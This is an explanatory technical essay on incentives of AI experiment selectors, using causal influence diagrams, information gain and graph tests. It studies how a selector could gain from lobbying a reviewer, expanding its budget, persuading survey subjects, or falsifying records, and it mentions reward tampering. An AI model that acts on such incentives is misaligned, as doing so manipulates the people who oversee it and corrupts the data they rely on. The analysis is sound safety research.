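# Incentives of systems that choose experiments: analysis with causal influence diagrams

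## Choosing experiments for one step or for a whole campaign

An experiment selector is a system that chooses which experiment to run next, usually the one expected to give the most information about some unknown quantity or theory, called the target. Choosing experiments is one step in the scientific cycle that *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes, in which data from past experiments suggest hypotheses, the hypotheses suggest new experiments, and those experiments yield new data. For most of the history of science, people chose the experiments themselves. The robot scientist Adam, which worked on yeast genetics, was an early exception. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments that would discriminate among them, ran the experiments with laboratory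 robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a newer system at Chalmers University of Technology that also recommends yeast experiments and evaluates the outcomes, but with the help of large language models. Experiments need not involve a laboratory. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), language models played Twenty Questions by picking, at each turn, the question with the highest expected information about the answer.

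A selector that only collects knowledge may be harmless for some purposes, but it still acts on the world through the experiments it picks. Each experiment uses up material, moves an instrument or takes somebody's time, and so changes which experiments can come next. If the options include steps such as requesting a larger budget or asking for permission, the selector also acts on people. An incentive here is something the best policy for a given objective would do because it serves that objective. A system can have incentives without having desires or feelings, since it needs only an objective and a policy that scores well on it. The next section gives the exact definitions.

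Budgets and permissions vary in real laboratories. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which chemical samples to inject into a measuring instrument, within limits that an expert had approved in advance. The software refused an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had enabled the agent's permission to act. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 by editing the campaign record directly, because the interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign. The decision was the researcher's own, but it changed how much the agent could measure, and a selector might have reason to influence a variable of that kind.

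King counts it as an advantage of science, as a field for AI, that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter. That is true of yeast and chemical reactions, but it hardly covers the reviewers, budgets and instruments on which a selector's results also depend. The issue remains even if a system is interested only in knowledge. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau defined an idealised agent whose whole goal is to explore its world optimally, and this agent still has to act in order to explore. The issue is also relevant to Scientist AI, a proposal for AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it, once such a system helps choose experiments.

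### Measuring what an experiment teaches

To rank experiments, a selector needs a measure of how much it can expect to learn from each. The usual measure goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applied entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Active Inference with People* (2026) calls this a purely epistemic objective and contrasts it with studies such as clinical trials, where some outcomes are better than others in themselves and the design should reflect that.

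Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A yes/no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. At odds of 70 to 30 the entropy is 0.881 bits, and it is zero when the answer is certain.

Write θ for the target, d for the design of an experiment (everything the selector can set about it) and y for the outcome. The information gained from a particular outcome is the entropy of θ before the experiment minus the entropy of θ after it. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the selector averages over the outcomes that its model predicts. The result is the expected information gain, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define in a form equivalent to

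EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, d)].

Here E is the average over outcomes, and H(θ | y, d) is the uncertainty about the target that remains once the outcome is known. The full expression equals the mutual information between target and outcome, given the design, which measures how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other on average.

A yes/no target at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If a test errs 30% of the time, whichever answer is true, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a true "yes" at 0.7 after a "yes" result and 0.3 after a "no" result. Either way, 0.881 bits of entropy remain, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits, about an eighth of the original uncertainty.

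Mutual information is symmetric, so the expected information gain can also be calculated from uncertainty about the test result. Before the test, this uncertainty is one bit, since "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Someone who knew the true answer would still have 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the result, because the test makes errors. The difference is again 0.119 bits. This calculation shows why the measure does not reward noise for its own sake. A coin toss has a very uncertain outcome, but knowing the target does not help predict it, so its expected information gain is zero.

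A single result can leave the selector less certain than before. Suppose the probability of "yes" is already 0.9, an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the same test returns "no". The probability of "yes" falls to 0.794 and the entropy rises to 0.734 bits. Averaged over both possible results, the test still reduces entropy by 0.044 bits, much less than it did at even odds. How much a test helps therefore depends on the results of earlier tests.

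All these figures come from the selector's model of the experiment. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as the match between that model and the process that generates the data. If the true error rate were 45%, a selector whose model used 30% would still score the test at 0.119 bits.

### The two objectives

Most research programmes involve more than one experiment, and the measure extends to a sequence in two ways. Let hₜ₋₁ stand for the history before experiment t, meaning all earlier designs and outcomes. A one-step selector, also called greedy or myopic, chooses

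dₜ = the design d that maximises EIG(d | hₜ₋₁).

Such a selector updates its probabilities after every result and uses them to pick the next experiment. But it does not account for how the current choice affects later ones, a limitation that *MD-BED* (2026) describes as typical of conventional adaptive design.

A campaign-level selector counts every experiment in a planned sequence of n. Because later choices depend on results that do not exist yet, it optimises a policy π, a rule that maps each possible history to a design, so that dₜ = π(hₜ₋₁). The objective is to find

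the policy π that maximises E[EIG(d₁) + EIG(d₂ | h₁) + … + EIG(dₙ | hₙ₋₁)].

*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) uses the chain rule of mutual information to show that the sum equals the information that all the outcomes together provide about the target. Every policy therefore has the same expected score whether it is rewarded after each experiment or once at the end for total progress. Both selectors measure information about the target, and they differ only in how many experiments they count.

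That difference can change the first choice. Huan and colleagues describe the situation before each experiment by the current beliefs about the target and a "physical state", such as the position of a movable sensor, which carries over from one experiment to the next. In their example, adapted from earlier work by Shen and Huan, a sensor takes four measurements of a drifting plume of contaminant to find the source's location, strength and width. The score is the total information gained minus a penalty for moving the sensor. Averaged over 10,000 simulated runs, a plan fixed in advance scored about 2.856, the greedy policy 3.057 and the campaign-level policy 3.435. The greedy policy tended to move the sensor towards the latest estimate of the source's location, while the campaign-level policy could also allow for where the plume would drift.

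*Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general reason for such gaps, which is that a full sequential design can include a measurement that provides less immediate information if it makes later measurements more informative. It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from planning alone. Some campaign-level methods train a neural network in advance to pick each design. Rainforth and colleagues attribute the improvement of these methods over greedy ones partly to foresight and partly to avoiding errors in the approximate calculations that greedy methods repeat at every step.

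Greedy selection is still common because it is simple to implement and works when the number of experiments is unknown. A campaign-level selector needs a horizon or a stopping rule. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) treats the decision to stop as part of the design problem. It proves that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, the best rule stops once the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. In that calculation, being able to run more experiments has its own value, even before their results are known.

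### Causal influence diagrams

The formulas rank policies but do not show how a choice raises the score. A better position for the sensor and a friendlier reviewer would both appear only as more bits. Causal influence diagrams show the paths by which each choice affects the score. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict what a system trained on a given objective will have reason to do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to study whether AI systems report what they know.

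A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same node. It has three kinds of node. A decision node represents what the system chooses. A utility node represents a number that counts towards the objective, and no arrows leave it. The system's policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. All other nodes are structure nodes, whether or not the system can observe them, such as the true value of the target, the accuracy of an instrument or the mood of a user.

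An arrow into a structure or utility node stands for a direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the system knows the value at the other end when it decides. In one of the examples from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An information link runs from the applicant's high school to the prediction, because the model receives the school as an input. No such link runs from race, but race influences which school an applicant attended, so the diagram contains the route

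race → high school → predicted grade.

A route like this, which follows the direction of every arrow, is called a directed path. Race can affect the model's output through such a path even if race is not an input.

Directed paths can also lead out of a decision. In a second example the decision is which posts to show a user and the utility is the number of clicks. One path goes straight from posts to clicks. Another goes

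posts → user's opinions → clicks.

The opinions are a mediator here, a variable on a causal path from the decision to a utility node. The designers intended the first path, but the second gives the system a reason to change opinions. For example, if more emotional users click more predictably, the system has a reason to show posts that stir up strong emotions.

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram asserts that no direct influence exists, so missing arrows matter as much as drawn ones. The diagram also contains no quantities. It can show that a path from decision to utility is open, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another. Comparing their strength requires assigning numbers to the variables.

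### The reviewer example

The following case is small enough to work out by hand. A laboratory needs the answer to one yes/no question, and the selector starts from even odds, so there is exactly 1 bit to learn. The selector has two time slots, and in slot 1 it chooses one of three actions: TEST runs a rough test on the question, CALIBRATE improves the rough test, and LOBBY persuades a reviewer who controls access to a more precise test.

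| Choice in slot 1 | Data in slot 1 | Error of the rough test in slot 2 | Chance that the reviewer approves the precise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | one result, with error 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CALIBRATE | none | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LOBBY | none | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In slot 2 the laboratory runs the most informative test it has permission to run. If the reviewer has approved the precise test, the laboratory runs that test, with an error of 0.05. Otherwise it runs the rough test, whose error depends on the choice made in slot 1. Because this rule is fixed, the selector makes only one decision, in slot 1, which keeps the example within the single-decision setting that Everitt and colleagues analyse.

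We also assume that each test errs equally often in both directions, that errors in the two slots are independent, that the reviewer's decision does not depend on the true answer to the question, and that each of the three actions uses up only its slot. The one-step selector counts the expected information from slot 1, and the campaign-level selector counts it from both slots.

The numbers are invented, but the options are meant to be familiar. CALIBRATE and LOBBY both produce no data now but may allow a better test later. CALIBRATE acts on an instrument and LOBBY acts on a person's judgement, but neither objective has a term for that difference.

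## Four incentives and the graph test for each

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four concepts for identifying the variables that a system such as an experiment selector has reason to use or influence. A variable has value of information if the decision-maker would do better by knowing it, and value of control if the decision-maker would do better by setting it. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision when the variable changes. It has an instrumental control incentive if the decision can change expected utility through its effect on the variable. Each concept has a test that needs only the diagram, though problems with several decisions need extra steps.

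### From a diagram to a model

A structural causal influence model adds to the diagram the random inputs and functions that the definitions need. Every node has its own random input, which stands for all the factors that the diagram leaves out. Every node except the decision also has a function that computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its random input. The random inputs and the decision together determine the value of every other node. The random inputs are independent of one another, so any cause that two nodes share has to appear in the diagram as a node.

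Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test scores directly, because students can watch the recording, and indirectly, because fewer of them come to class. Illness among the students also affects attendance. With some invented numbers, the functions could be:

- Illness is present in half of all weeks, at random.
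- Attendance is 80%, minus 30 points if the lecture is online, minus 20 points in a week with illness.
- The average test score is 40, plus half the attendance figure, plus 20 if the lecture is online.

The decision has no function until somebody chooses a policy, which computes the decision from whatever the decision-maker observes and a random input, which allows randomized choices. This lecturer observes nothing beforehand, so the policy is a choice between the two options. Average attendance falls from 70% without a recording to 40% with one, while the average score rises from 75 to 80. The optimal policy is to put the lecture online.

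Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, the kind Judea Pearl developed, which we can use to work out the effects of hypothetical changes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and keeps all other functions the same. If the lecture is online and something forces attendance to 80%, the score is 40 + 40 + 20 = 100, with or without illness. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function of the same parents, such as when a new rule cancels the 30-point drop in attendance.

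Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Causal Machine Learning* with a garden sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about how much it rained. They don't learn this if they set the running time themselves, because the season then no longer determines it.

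A nested counterfactual passes the effect of a decision through one variable only. Suppose the lecture is online but attendance stays at the level it would have had without the recording, which is 80% in a healthy week and 60% in a week with illness. The scores would be 100 and 90, or 95 on average. The actual average is 80, so the decision lowers the average score by 15 points through its effect on attendance.

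### Which observations can matter

Most of the graph tests depend on knowing which observations a decision-maker can safely ignore. The tool for this is d-separation, a rule for telling whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them, so the rule covers every route between the two variables, whichever way its arrows point. Each node in the middle of a route has one of three patterns:

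- In a chain, A → B → C, the route is open at B unless B is known.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the route is also open at B unless B is known.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the route is closed at B unless B, or something downstream of B, is known.

A route is open if it is open at every node along the way. Two variables are d-separated if no route between them is open. They are then independent, given what is known, in every model with that graph.

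Colliders work the opposite way from chains and forks. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Learning of an earthquake normally doesn't change the owner's estimate of the chance of a burglary. But once the owner knows the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The same is true if the owner gets a call from the security company, because the call is downstream of the alarm.

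An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. You can check this by hand by marking the decision and the other observations as known, then tracing every route from the observation to those utility nodes. If any route stays open, the observation is requisite.

In the grade-prediction example, the decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy. The university's model receives gender as well as high school, and the full diagram has these arrows:

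race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The test for the high school treats the predicted grade and gender as known. The route high school → education → grade → accuracy is open because it is a chain whose intermediate nodes are unknown, so the high school is requisite.

The test for gender takes the predicted grade and the high school as known. The only arrow from gender leads to the predicted grade. The route from there to accuracy is closed because the predicted grade is a known node in a chain. The other route turns back at the predicted grade towards the high school. The predicted grade is a known collider on this route, which leaves it open at that point, but the high school is also known and closes it. No other routes exist, so gender is nonrequisite. This result depends on the diagram's assumption that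 gender has no effect on the grades themselves.

To get the minimal reduction of a diagram, we delete every information link from a nonrequisite observation. Here, the only such link is the arrow from gender to predicted grade.

Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links. The proof starts from any optimal policy and fixes one possible value for each nonrequisite observation. A new policy then makes the decisions the old one would make if those observations always had the fixed values. Given the decision and the remaining observations, the true values don't affect expected utility, so the new policy is also optimal. The tests for three of the four concepts rely on this result.

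### Value of information and response incentives

Write V* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. A variable X has value of information if

V*(with the link X → decision) > V*(without it).

The definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision, because adding a link from a downstream variable to the decision would create a loop. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin flip and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before guessing lets the player raise their average earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

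The graph test is to add the link from X to the decision and check whether X is then a requisite observation. If it is not, some optimal policy does not depend on X, so removing the link does not lower the maximum expected utility.

Response incentives concern what the decision depends on, including variables that the decision-maker never sees. A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some setting ε of all the random inputs,

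decision(ε) under do(X = x) ≠ decision(ε).

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in X. The policy stays fixed while X changes, so the system cannot prepare for the intervention by switching to another policy, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. It can respond only if the change in X affects something it observes.

A diagram passes the test for a response incentive on X if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. To see why the path is necessary, take an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Without the path, changing X cannot affect those observations, so the policy makes the same decision. This rules out the incentive, which by definition requires every optimal policy to respond to X.

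In the grade example, the minimal reduction keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. The reduction removes the arrow from gender, so a response incentive on gender is impossible. A particular model might still use gender, but it could predict as accurately as possible without it.

The response incentive test can be used to study fairness. A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a person's race or gender would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An older test, which looked only for a directed path in the original diagram, shows that unfairness is possible for both race and gender, but the response incentive test shows that the objective can require it only for race.

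Removing the high school from the model's inputs removes the response incentive on race but gives race value of information. When the high school is an input, race adds no information about grades. Without it, the route race → high school → education → grade → accuracy is open, and knowing race would improve the prediction. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model may accidentally gain access to race through inputs that correlate with it. A variable can therefore have one of these properties without the other, so a designer who checked only one could miss a problem.

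Response incentives are sometimes exactly what a designer wants. A system should respond to its shutdown button, for example.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable X has value of control if the decision-maker could do better by choosing the function for X as well as the policy:

max over π and g of E[U with g as the function for X] > max over π of E[U].

Here π is a policy, U is total utility and g is a soft intervention on X. In Carey's coin game, a player who cannot see the coin but can set it to heads earns 1 every time, so the value of control is also 0.5. In the lecture example, a lecturer who could abolish illness would raise the average score from 80 to 85, so the value of control for illness is 5 points.

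The diagram admits value of control for X if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may run through the decision. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. The firmware has value of control only because it provides better information, much as calibrating an instrument does for a laboratory.

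The proof again uses a policy that relies only on requisite observations. For any function g that replaces X's original function, some such policy is optimal in the altered model. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility node, that policy scores the same when X's original function is restored. The decision-maker could therefore have reached that score without controlling X.

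Value of control takes no account of what the decision-maker is able to influence. The lecturer would gain from abolishing illness but cannot do it. Instrumental control incentives cover only variables that the decision can reach. Let X(d) be the value that X would have if the decision were d. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

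E[U under do(X = X(d))] ≠ E[U],

where both averages are for the same observations. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual. Everything follows from the policy's own decision, except that X behaves as if the decision had been d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the system two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through X and another that influences it in every other way. X has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

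For attendance, the two sides are 95 and 80, so attendance has an instrumental control incentive. The lecturer's decision does not affect illness, so both sides are 80 and illness has no such incentive.

The graph test is a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

The test gives the same result on the original diagram and the minimal reduction, because the reduction removes only links into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision never returns to it. The path is necessary because the two sides are equal without it. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, then X(d) is X, and the intervention changes nothing. If no directed path runs from X to a utility node, X may change but utility does not.

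In the content-recommendation example, the path posts → user's opinions → clicks meets this condition. Everitt and colleagues also describe a change to the objective after which the path no longer meets it.

The definition uses "≠" rather than ">", so a decision's effect on X can create an instrumental control incentive even if that effect lowers the score. In the lecture example, putting the lecture online lowers attendance, which takes 15 points off the score, but the lecturer does it because the recording adds more than that. Attendance has an instrumental control incentive even though the score would be higher if the decision left attendance alone. An instrumental control incentive on X therefore does not establish that the system acts in order to change X. Intention, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines it, comes closer to that, although the paper proves that the two concepts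 share the same graph test.

The definition also excludes side effects. Suppose streaming the lecture slows the campus network, but this has no effect on test scores. Network speed then has no instrumental control incentive, even though every optimal policy reduces it. Carey adds another concept, the impact incentive, for such cases. It applies when every optimal policy can shift a variable by more than a chosen amount from its value under some baseline policy. The graph test requires only that the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision.

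### What "admits" means

A single diagram fits many models, because the same arrows can go with different functions and probabilities. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one of those models has it. The four tests are sound, which means that if a diagram fails a test, none of its models has the incentive. They are also complete, which means that if a diagram passes, at least one of its models has the incentive, though a particular system that fits the diagram may not.

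Illness in the lecture example shows the difference. The route illness → attendance → score is open, so the diagram admits value of information for illness. With the numbers above, however, the lecturer would gain nothing from knowing about it:

| | Score if online | Score if not online |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy week | 85 | 80 |
| Week with illness | 75 | 70 |

Putting the lecture online is better in both kinds of week. Now change one function and keep every arrow. Suppose the recording adds its 20 points only when attendance is below 40%:

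| | Score if online | Score if not online |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy week | 65 | 80 |
| Week with illness | 75 | 70 |

A lecturer who knows whether students are ill can now average 77.5 by recording only when they are. Without that knowledge, the lecturer does best by never recording, which averages 75. Illness therefore has a value of information of 2.5 points in this model and zero in the first, even though both models have the same diagram.

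To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the incentive exists for every diagram that passes the graph test. This is easy for instrumental control incentives. Each node after the decision on the path through X to utility copies the node before it, and all nodes off the path are set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The optimal policy chooses 1, and utility falls to 0 if X is given the value it would have had under decision 0.

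Value of information is harder, because an open route shows only that utility can depend on X. Knowing X may still not improve the decision, as the first of the two tables illustrates. The model constructed for this case has a hidden variable that is either −1 or 1. Utility is 1 if the decision matches the hidden variable and −1 if it doesn't. The observations together reveal the hidden value, but without X the best possible average utility is zero. Earlier researchers had proved that the test for value of information is sound, and Everitt and colleagues supplied what they call the first correct proof that it is complete.

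We don't know how often a model has an incentive that its diagram admits. Carey points out that variables connected by an open route are statistically dependent in almost all models. A similar result for incentives might be provable, but he leaves the question open in his thesis.

The guarantees also require a diagram whose arrows are causal, and data alone may not be enough to identify the right arrows. Suppose that a decision fixes X exactly and that X alone determines utility. The correct diagram is decision → X → utility, and it admits an instrumental control incentive on X. A diagram with arrows from the decision to X and from the decision directly to utility would fit the same data under every policy. That diagram has no path from X to utility, so the test would wrongly rule out the incentive.

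### How the terms changed

Some of these concepts had different names in earlier papers. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an observation incentive as positive value of information and an intervention incentive as positive value of control. They recognised that a variable could have an intervention incentive even if the system could not affect it. They gave the example that people may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it.

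The following year, Carey and colleagues treated this as a shortcoming, because the old terms overstated the incentives that shape a policy. Under those terms, for example, a chess program has an intervention incentive to make the other player resign at once, although none of its moves can force a resignation. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were permanently broken. Carey and colleagues introduced control incentives, which apply only if the decision can affect the variable, and response incentives, which apply only if the variable can affect the decision. The 2021 paper renamed control incentives and returned to the older terms from decision analysis for intervention and observation incentives.

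| Earlier name | Name since 2021 | Graph test for X |
|---|---|---|
| Observation incentive (2019) | Value of information | X is requisite after adding a link from X to the decision |
| Response incentive (2020) | Response incentive | Directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Intervention incentive (2019) | Value of control | Directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction |
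| Control incentive (2020) | Instrumental control incentive | Directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

The two original concepts are still useful when a diagram may be incomplete. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that a particular sequence of moves in a *Super Mario* game can make the game run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn from the rules of the game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. The test for instrumental control incentives would rule out any incentive to tamper with that program, but the program would still have value of control, because it would be worth controlling if a way existed. The same applies if a laboratory's diagram leaves out an arrow from its selector to the person who approves experiments.

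## Drawing the diagram of an experiment selector

To run the graph tests on an experiment selector, we need its causal influence diagram. The published incentive theory does not cover experiment selectors, so we work out the diagram from the theory's general rules. Drawing two experiments is enough, even for a long campaign. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses similarly small diagrams for systems that learn from rewards over many steps. They show two actions and three states, which is enough for an early action to affect a later reward.

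### The nodes of one experiment

It helps to add the nodes roughly in causal order and to ask, at each one, which other nodes affect it directly.

1. The target is a structure node. No information link runs from it to any decision, because the selector does not know its value.
2. The design decision has as its options the experiments that the selector can request. Information links run into it from everything the selector can consult, such as past data and instrument logs.
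3. The apparatus and the sample need a node for their condition, for example calibration or purity. An arrow from the design goes here if setting up the experiment changes that condition.
4. The people involved get a node if they can affect the result or the access to a test. They may be operators, reviewers or participants in a study.
5. The outcome is what physically happens. Its arrows come from the target, the design, the apparatus and sample, and any people who affect the result.
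6. The record is what ends up in the log. It has an arrow from the outcome and from anything else that can change the log, such as a faulty sensor or the person who enters the data.
7. The belief is the selector's set of probabilities for the target. Its arrows come from the record, from the previous belief and from the design, since the same reading can mean different things in different experiments.
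8. The gain node is the utility node. It holds the entropy of the previous belief minus the entropy of the new one, so both beliefs point to it.

The intended route is

design → outcome → record → belief → gain,

and the target joins it at the outcome. No arrow runs straight from the apparatus to the belief, because the selector learns about the instrument only from the log. If the instrument drifts and nobody notices, the belief will be wrong but the gain node will still show a gain.

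According to *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), only variables that contribute value of their own need a value node, though others may still matter through their effects. A pure information objective therefore has gain nodes and no other utility nodes. The budget and a working instrument don't get utility nodes, even though the selector benefits from both. If the objective also penalizes moving a sensor, as in the plume example from Huan and colleagues, that penalty gets its own utility node.

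### Links to the next experiment

The second experiment repeats the same nodes, and four kinds of link join it to the first:

- Equipment: arrows run from the first design, and from the earlier condition of the apparatus, to its later condition. A test can use up a sample, wear out a part or leave the instrument better calibrated.
- Budget: an arrow runs from the first design to the money or time remaining, and another from there to the second outcome.
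- Permissions: the first design can affect the people who grant access. Their decision then affects the second outcome.
- Data: the first belief feeds into the second. Information links also run from the first design and record to the second design decision.

The arrows from budget and permissions go to the outcome rather than the decision because, in the models behind the graph tests, an arrow into a decision shows only what the system knows when it decides. The decision always has the same options, and a request that nobody approves produces no result. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines models in which earlier variables can limit the options themselves, as a bank balance limits spending. These models are closer to how a laboratory works, but the proofs of the graph tests do not cover them.

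Data can also influence people. If promising results may persuade a funder to extend the budget, the diagram needs an arrow from the record to the funder. In one of their designs, by contrast, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume that the data from which a system learns a user's wishes are private to the system and have no direct effect on the world. They remark that such assumptions are easy to miss without careful causal modelling. Missing arrows deserve particular attention when results are public.

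### Three modelling choices

If the target has a fixed value, like the speed of light, no arrow enters its node, and an instrumental control incentive on it is impossible. If the experiment can change the target, as a survey may change a voter's opinion, we need two nodes, one for the target's value before the experiment and one for its value afterwards, with an arrow from the design to the later one.

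The gain node then has to refer to either the earlier opinion or the later one. Suppose a voter is equally likely to favour "yes" or "no", and a persuasive questionnaire leaves nine voters in ten favouring "yes". The earlier opinion has an entropy of 1 bit and the later one 0.469 bits, so a selector scored on its certainty about the later opinion gains 0.531 bits without measuring anything. That is more than four times the 0.119 bits it would gain from a test that errs 30% of the time. Scoring certainty about the earlier opinion removes this reward, because the selector learns nothing about what the voter used to think from persuasion alone.

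A second choice is whether to make the outcome and the record separate nodes. Merging them means assuming that the record always matches the outcome, so the diagram can't represent observation manipulation. With two nodes, an arrow can run from the design, or from a person, to the record without passing through the outcome. Separate nodes are the safer default because the extra node does no harm if the record is always accurate.

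The gain node can depend on the record, the truth or a prediction. In the eight steps above, it depends on the record through the belief, so a falsified record can raise the score just as a real result can.

To make it read the truth, we add an arrow from the target to the gain node and score the change in the probability of the true answer:

gain = log₂(probability of the true answer after) − log₂(probability of the true answer before).

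If the test has a 30% error rate and the starting odds are even, a correct result raises the probability of the true answer from 0.5 to 0.7 and scores 0.485 bits. A wrong result lowers it to 0.3 and scores −0.737 bits. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.119 bits, the same as the expected information gain. The average scores differ when the selector's model is wrong. If the true error rate is 45%, the score based on the truth averages −0.065 bits, while the score based on the record stays at 0.119 bits. Scoring against the truth requires someone to know it, which is realistic in a simulation or a game of Twenty Questions but rarely in research.

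A gain node based on a prediction represents a design's expected information gain under the selector's model, calculated before the experiment runs. Its incoming arrows come from the design and the previous belief, not from that experiment's outcome or record. The first experiment's record can still affect the second gain node, because the second prediction is based on the belief updated after the first experiment.

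The version to draw depends on what the system optimises. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that produces its data. The version with a prediction fits a selector that calculates scores from a built-in model, while the version with a record fits one trained on the scores of completed experiments.

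A more radical change is to make the belief a decision. The selector would then choose which probabilities to report, and the utility node would compare the report with the truth. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the system's own decisions, the only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. The eight-step diagram doesn't meet this condition, because the record reaches the gain node through the belief without passing through a decision. If the belief were a reported one, the record would meet the condition, though the selector might still collect information in unwelcome ways. This version again needs somebody who knows the truth, and it adds another decision to the diagram.

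### Several decisions

A campaign has one design decision per experiment, but the main graph tests are proved for a single decision. With several decisions, the usefulness of an observation at one step depends on the observations and choices made at the other steps. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a random bit and two decisions in a row. Utility is 1 if the second decision matches the bit. The bit can be observed at both decisions, so ignoring it at the first loses no utility, even though the first decision could be used to pass the bit on to the second.

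One solution is to treat the whole policy as a single decision. Before the campaign starts, the selector picks a rule that maps every possible history to a design. The individual designs become structure nodes, since the rule and the data determine them. Everitt and colleagues note that the single-decision setting is adequate for this kind of choice, and it fits the campaign-level objective, which is already a maximum over policies. But the number of possible rules grows quickly. With three designs and two possible results per experiment, there are 27 rules for two experiments and more than 14 million for four. The graph tests do not require listing the rules, although finding the best rule may.

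This method works well for control incentives, although, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out, we can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to. It is much less useful for observations, because nearly everything in the campaign is now downstream of the one decision, and neither value of information nor response incentives apply to downstream variables. For example, we could not ask whether the selector has reason to respond to a stop order after the third experiment.

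Another option is to fix the later choices by a rule and analyse only the first. Benthall and Lujan illustrate this with a consumer who lives for two periods. Money not spent in the first period earns interest and is available in the second. The best plan in the second period is to spend everything, so a rule can replace that decision, and the only choice left is how much to spend in the first. They call the savings a bridge variable because savings connect the two periods. In a campaign, the bridge variables are equipment, budget, permissions and data.

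Everitt, Fox and colleagues object that later policies are not always fixed. Value of information, for example, depends on what would happen if the system could see something new, and a later decision might well adapt to that. They suggest that the single-decision test is safe when nothing else adapts to the change. A laboratory protocol that nobody will revise meets this condition, but a selector that replans its second experiment may not.

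The rule assumed for the other steps also matters. In Carey's example, a lock has two dials, each set by a separate decision, and opens only if both show 9. If the first decision picks 9, the second has an instrumental control incentive on its own dial. If we fix the first decision at 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second one does, and the incentive disappears. An analysis that assumes a poor rule can therefore miss an incentive that a good selector would have.

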